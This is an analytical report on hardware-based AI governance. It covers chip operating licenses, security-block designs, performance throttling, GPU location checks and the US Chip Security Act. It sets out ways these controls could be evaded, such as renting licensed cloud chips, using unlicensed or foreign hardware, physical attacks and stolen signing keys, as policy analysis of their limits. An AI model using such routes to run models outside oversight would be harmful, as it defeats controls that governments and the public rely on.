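The design would have made the 2026 attack on the Xbox One much harder, because the electrical interference would have had to succeed separately in thousands of places instead of one. If bypassing one block's check took 100 attempts, a chip with 1,000 blocks would take 100,000, and only if the blocks already bypassed stayed unlocked while the attacker worked on the rest. Petrie suggests adding circuits that reset a block's allowance when they detect interference, and restarting the chip resets every block's allowance to zero.

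The main version also stores only the authority's public key, which isn't secret, so the key extraction that defeated TEEs would not help an attacker. But thousands of copies of one circuit would all share any flaw in its design. Petrie therefore proposes mixing several kinds of block, with different signature algorithms and some with no cryptography. That precaution looks wiser now that an AI model has found the weakness in the signature scheme HAWK.

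Ansari points out that if the checks are spread out, the blocks can't all sit inside one tamper-proof enclosure, as a single security processor can. However, a single processor is a single point of failure.

| Design | Attacks it should resist | Main weakness | Built or tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Licensing by firmware (2024) | Changed or outdated firmware, reused licenses | Physical attacks | No public prototype |
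| Security module (2024) | The same, plus known flaws that owners leave unrepaired, and tampering once hardened | One target to break | Many of the parts exist in current chips |
| Security blocks (2025) | Physical attacks, even by well-funded groups | A shared design flaw or a stolen signing key | No public prototype |

CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop adequate hardware security. Ansari cites a further four years for the new chips to become widespread enough. If a company started in January 2027, its chips would become widespread enough between mid-2032 and early 2035.

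In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) tested a related idea in simulation: a chip that slows AI work by restricting parts of its memory system. On a simulated Nvidia A100, cutting one such resource to an eighth reduced performance by up to 80%. They consider a full shutdown too blunt because it also stops harmless work on the same chip. However, someone with stolen weights could still run the model under an 80% cut by waiting five times as long.

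### Nvidia's mining limiter, 2021 to 2022

The closest precedent on a graphics chip is a limiter that Nvidia built into gaming cards. In February 2021, during a shortage of graphics cards, Nvidia announced that its new GeForce RTX 3060 would detect mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and run it at about half speed, so that miners would leave the cards to gamers. The card's chip, firmware and driver (the software that lets a computer use the card) had to authenticate one another, which Nvidia said would prevent anyone from removing the limit.

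In mid-March, about three weeks after the card went on sale, Nvidia accidentally disabled the limiter by releasing a test driver for developers that still contained internal code for switching it off. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but miners had already saved copies. The authentication did not block the driver because it came from Nvidia.

From May 2021, Nvidia sold several cards with a revised limiter. By August, a mining program called NBMiner had recovered about 70% of full speed, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed on most of the limited cards. Nvidia dropped the limiter that October, a month after Ethereum stopped using miners.

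A chip license could fail in the same way as the first limiter. Petrie warns that a flaw in any signed firmware release could be exploited indefinitely on chips whose owners never install a later release. Petrie also thinks offline licensing is probably simpler than the mining limiter, because the chip doesn't have to recognize what kind of work it is doing. NBMiner and NiceHash got around that recognition step, but without it, a licensed chip will run a stolen model just as it would any other.

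### How much hardware a stolen model needs

A chip license can stop someone with readable weights from running the model only if they can't get enough hardware that runs without a license. They need at least enough memory to hold the weights. When the weights are rounded to half a byte per parameter, which is common, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 35 gigabytes and one with 2.8 trillion takes up 1,400 gigabytes.

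| Hardware | For 70 billion parameters | For 2.8 trillion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI chips with 80 GB | 1 | 18 |
| AI chips with 288 GB | 1 | 5 |
| Gaming cards with 24 GB | 2 | 59 |

These numbers cover the weights alone. Eighteen 80-gigabyte chips would have only 40 gigabytes left for the model's working data, so the operator would probably use three servers with eight chips each.

Twenty-four chips is very few by the standards of these proposals, which mostly came out of concern about training. Petrie's 2025 design, for example, is mainly meant to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more. A physical attack that is too slow for 10,000 chips may be practical for 24. At the invented price of $500 per device from the piracy example, modifying them would cost $12,000, plus the cost of working out how. Security blocks would hold up better than firmware here, because with 1,000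 blocks on each chip, the attacker would still face 24,000 of them.

Someone planning to run stolen weights probably wouldn't have to break a license check, because the AI chips already in use don't need a license. Governments could order owners to install new firmware that requires one. Where they can't, Petrie suggests, the US export control agency could make the update a condition for continuing to approve an owner's chip purchases by default, and device warranties could depend on it too. But the protection against old firmware takes effect only after the owner installs the new version, and someone planning to run stolen weights would refuse to install it.

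Unlicensed chips would gradually become less important for training. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip needed a license, the older chips would provide half of the total after ten months and a sixteenth after 40. This would limit a developer training a leading model, but someone who needs only 24 chips could use older ones until they wore out.

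Consumer hardware is another gap. CNAS wants these mechanisms mainly on data center chips and sees a use for limited ones on consumer cards only if export rules expand to cover those cards. Two gaming cards can run the smaller model in the table. The larger one can run without AI chips, because a big server can hold 1,400 gigabytes in ordinary memory. If that memory delivers 500 gigabytes per second and the model uses all its weights for every token, each token takes 2.8 seconds and a 500-token answer takes about 23 minutes. Many large models use only a small part of their weights for each token. If that part is one fortieth, the same answer takes about 35 seconds.

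Some manufacturers would also stay outside the scheme. CNAS argues that a few allied countries control the supply chain for the most advanced chips, so only a few governments would have to agree. Ansari warns that this concentration may not last much longer than it would take to develop the licensing technology. Chinese companies such as Huawei already make AI chips, and they would have no reason to obey an American licensing authority. Their chips wouldn't have to match Nvidia's best to run a stolen model, as long as they had enough memory and tolerable speed.

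Renting chips may be the easiest way around a chip license. A cloud company with valid licenses could rent its chips to a customer who then loads stolen weights. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain AI, recommends selling fewer chips to small buyers and offering them cloud access instead, which would keep chips in large data centers that governments can track. This would help against stolen models only if cloud companies could tell what their customers were running, but a TEE is designed to hide this from them.

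Petrie mentions future research on licenses that permit only particular weights or approved kinds of work. A list of banned models would be nearly useless, because changing one number in the weights produces a file that isn't on the list. A list of permitted models could work, but every researcher who retrained a model would need approval to run the result.

Chip licensing would therefore be most effective against someone who wants to train a stolen model further or offer it to millions of users. It would do little to stop a small group from running one copy.

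### Location checks

In public debate, people often confuse chip licenses with location verification, which is much closer to deployment. A location check shows where a chip is but doesn't stop it from running.

The most promising method measures delay. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers per millisecond. If the reply arrives after ten milliseconds, the round trip was at most 3,000 kilometers, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometers of the server. A slow connection can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer. The signing key has to stay in the chip, or a computer in Singapore could reply in place of a chip in Shanghai.

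*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy research institute IAPS, estimates that a software-only system for verifying chips' locations would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Dorsey (2026) notes in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have already demonstrated the method on H100 chips.

Nvidia now uses something similar. On November 30, 2026, it announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US export control agency. Nvidia introduced it in 2025, and it covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the software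 uses communication delays and data that the servers report about themselves.

Location checks don't stop someone from running stolen weights on a chip that is where it should be. They could still help indirectly by making it harder to smuggle chips to places where nobody would ask what the chips were running.

The two ideas can also be combined. *The Closing Window* suggests that governments require new chips to prove their location to function at all. This would work like offline licensing, except that the owner would have to prove the chip's location instead of supplying a license.

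### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

The US Congress is considering location checks for exported chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 (CSIS, *The Architecture of AI Leadership*), and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. Under the bill's central requirement, the Commerce Department would have a year after the bill became law to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced AI chips sent abroad, to show whether anyone had illegally diverted them (Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

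Despite its name, the mechanism doesn't have to be in the chip. The department could choose location checks based on network delay, or settle for periodic audits at the customer's site. Rehman argues that audits should be unannounced, since a customer who knows the date can hide things.

The bill is not yet law. In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Senator Banks's office, 2026) listed it among three chip bills that would probably go into the Senate's version of the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker whose approval the three bills needed. As of December 5, Congress had not released or voted on the final text.

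Under a clause in the bill, nobody may read it as requiring mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism." (Geofencing would disable a chip outside a permitted area.) CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, from an advocacy group that backs the bill, quotes this clause and concludes that the bill prohibits such mechanisms. But as quoted, the clause only keeps the bill from requiring them. A manufacturer could still add an off-switch voluntarily, and a later Congress could still require one.

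Critics have noticed that the proposed Chip Security Act could lead to chips that need a license to run. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* describes a version of the bill that would have the Commerce Department assess further mechanisms, including ones that slow a chip down or shut it off.

The act would not introduce offline licensing. It covers only exported chips, so it would not apply to someone running stolen weights on a server in Ohio.

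### Who could turn the chips off

Supporters of stronger mechanisms argue for them mostly as export controls. CNAS argues that chips with operating licenses would let the United States restrict particular users instead of whole countries, which would hurt American companies less, and would let governments change the rules after a sale. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that chips deactivate in unauthorized places, but concedes that such features are not meant to be perfectly secure. They would reduce the number of smuggled chips that work. That is a sensible goal for export controls, where each disabled chip helps, but it is less useful against a leaked model because the thief needs only a few working chips.

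Nvidia's public position is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposes even the Chip Security Act. In March 2026 it called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, but its Fleet Intelligence announcement less than three weeks later makes his account more believable.

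The association has a better argument about trust. It warned that rushing "complex, costly, and unproven security features" into law could undermine confidence in American chips, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. This seems exaggerated for location checks, since Nvidia already requires them of some customers, but it is a serious concern for off-switches, because a foreign buyer would depend on the goodwill of whoever issues the licenses.

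A stolen signing key would be the worst technical failure. Whoever had it could issue valid licenses for every chip that accepts its signatures, without tampering with the chips. Recovery would be hard in both of Petrie's designs. In the firmware version, the manufacturer could replace the public key with an update, but owners using forged licenses would refuse it. In the 2025 version, the public key is part of the circuit, so the manufacturer can't change it in chips already sold. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, which would limit the damage from a stolen key to one batch.

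Splitting the authority to sign would make theft less likely. Suppose five organizations each hold a key, a license needs any three signatures, and each key has a 2% chance per year of being stolen. If the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief gets three in the same year is about 0.008%. But if all five keep their keys in the same kind of security device, one flaw could expose them all. And if three of the five stop signing, because of a dispute, a cyberattack or lost keys, no chip gets a license.

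Petrie treats loss of the keys as an attack, since someone who destroyed every copy would permanently disable the chips. The proposed defenses are backups of the keys in several countries and licenses that last for days. The longer licenses would give the authority time to recover from an ordinary outage, but they also give a thief more time, as Microsoft's 180-day activations did.

Even without an attack, the system would sometimes refuse honest owners. If it wrongly refused one chip in 100,000 each day, a hospital with eight chips would expect one refusal in about 34 years. A company running a job that needs 10,000 chips at once would have about a 10% chance of an interruption every day. Microsoft could be lenient with Windows because an unlicensed copy did little harm, but a chip licensing authority that was equally lenient would allow the unauthorized use it was meant to prevent.

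Ansari thinks the main objection to remote shutdown is political, because many governments won't accept a foreign authority having the power to disable their computers. Requiring several countries to agree before anyone could shut chips down might reassure them, but nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail. Until someone does, governments that fear a shutdown have a reason to buy chips from makers outside the scheme, and each purchase adds to the hardware that could run a stolen model without a license.
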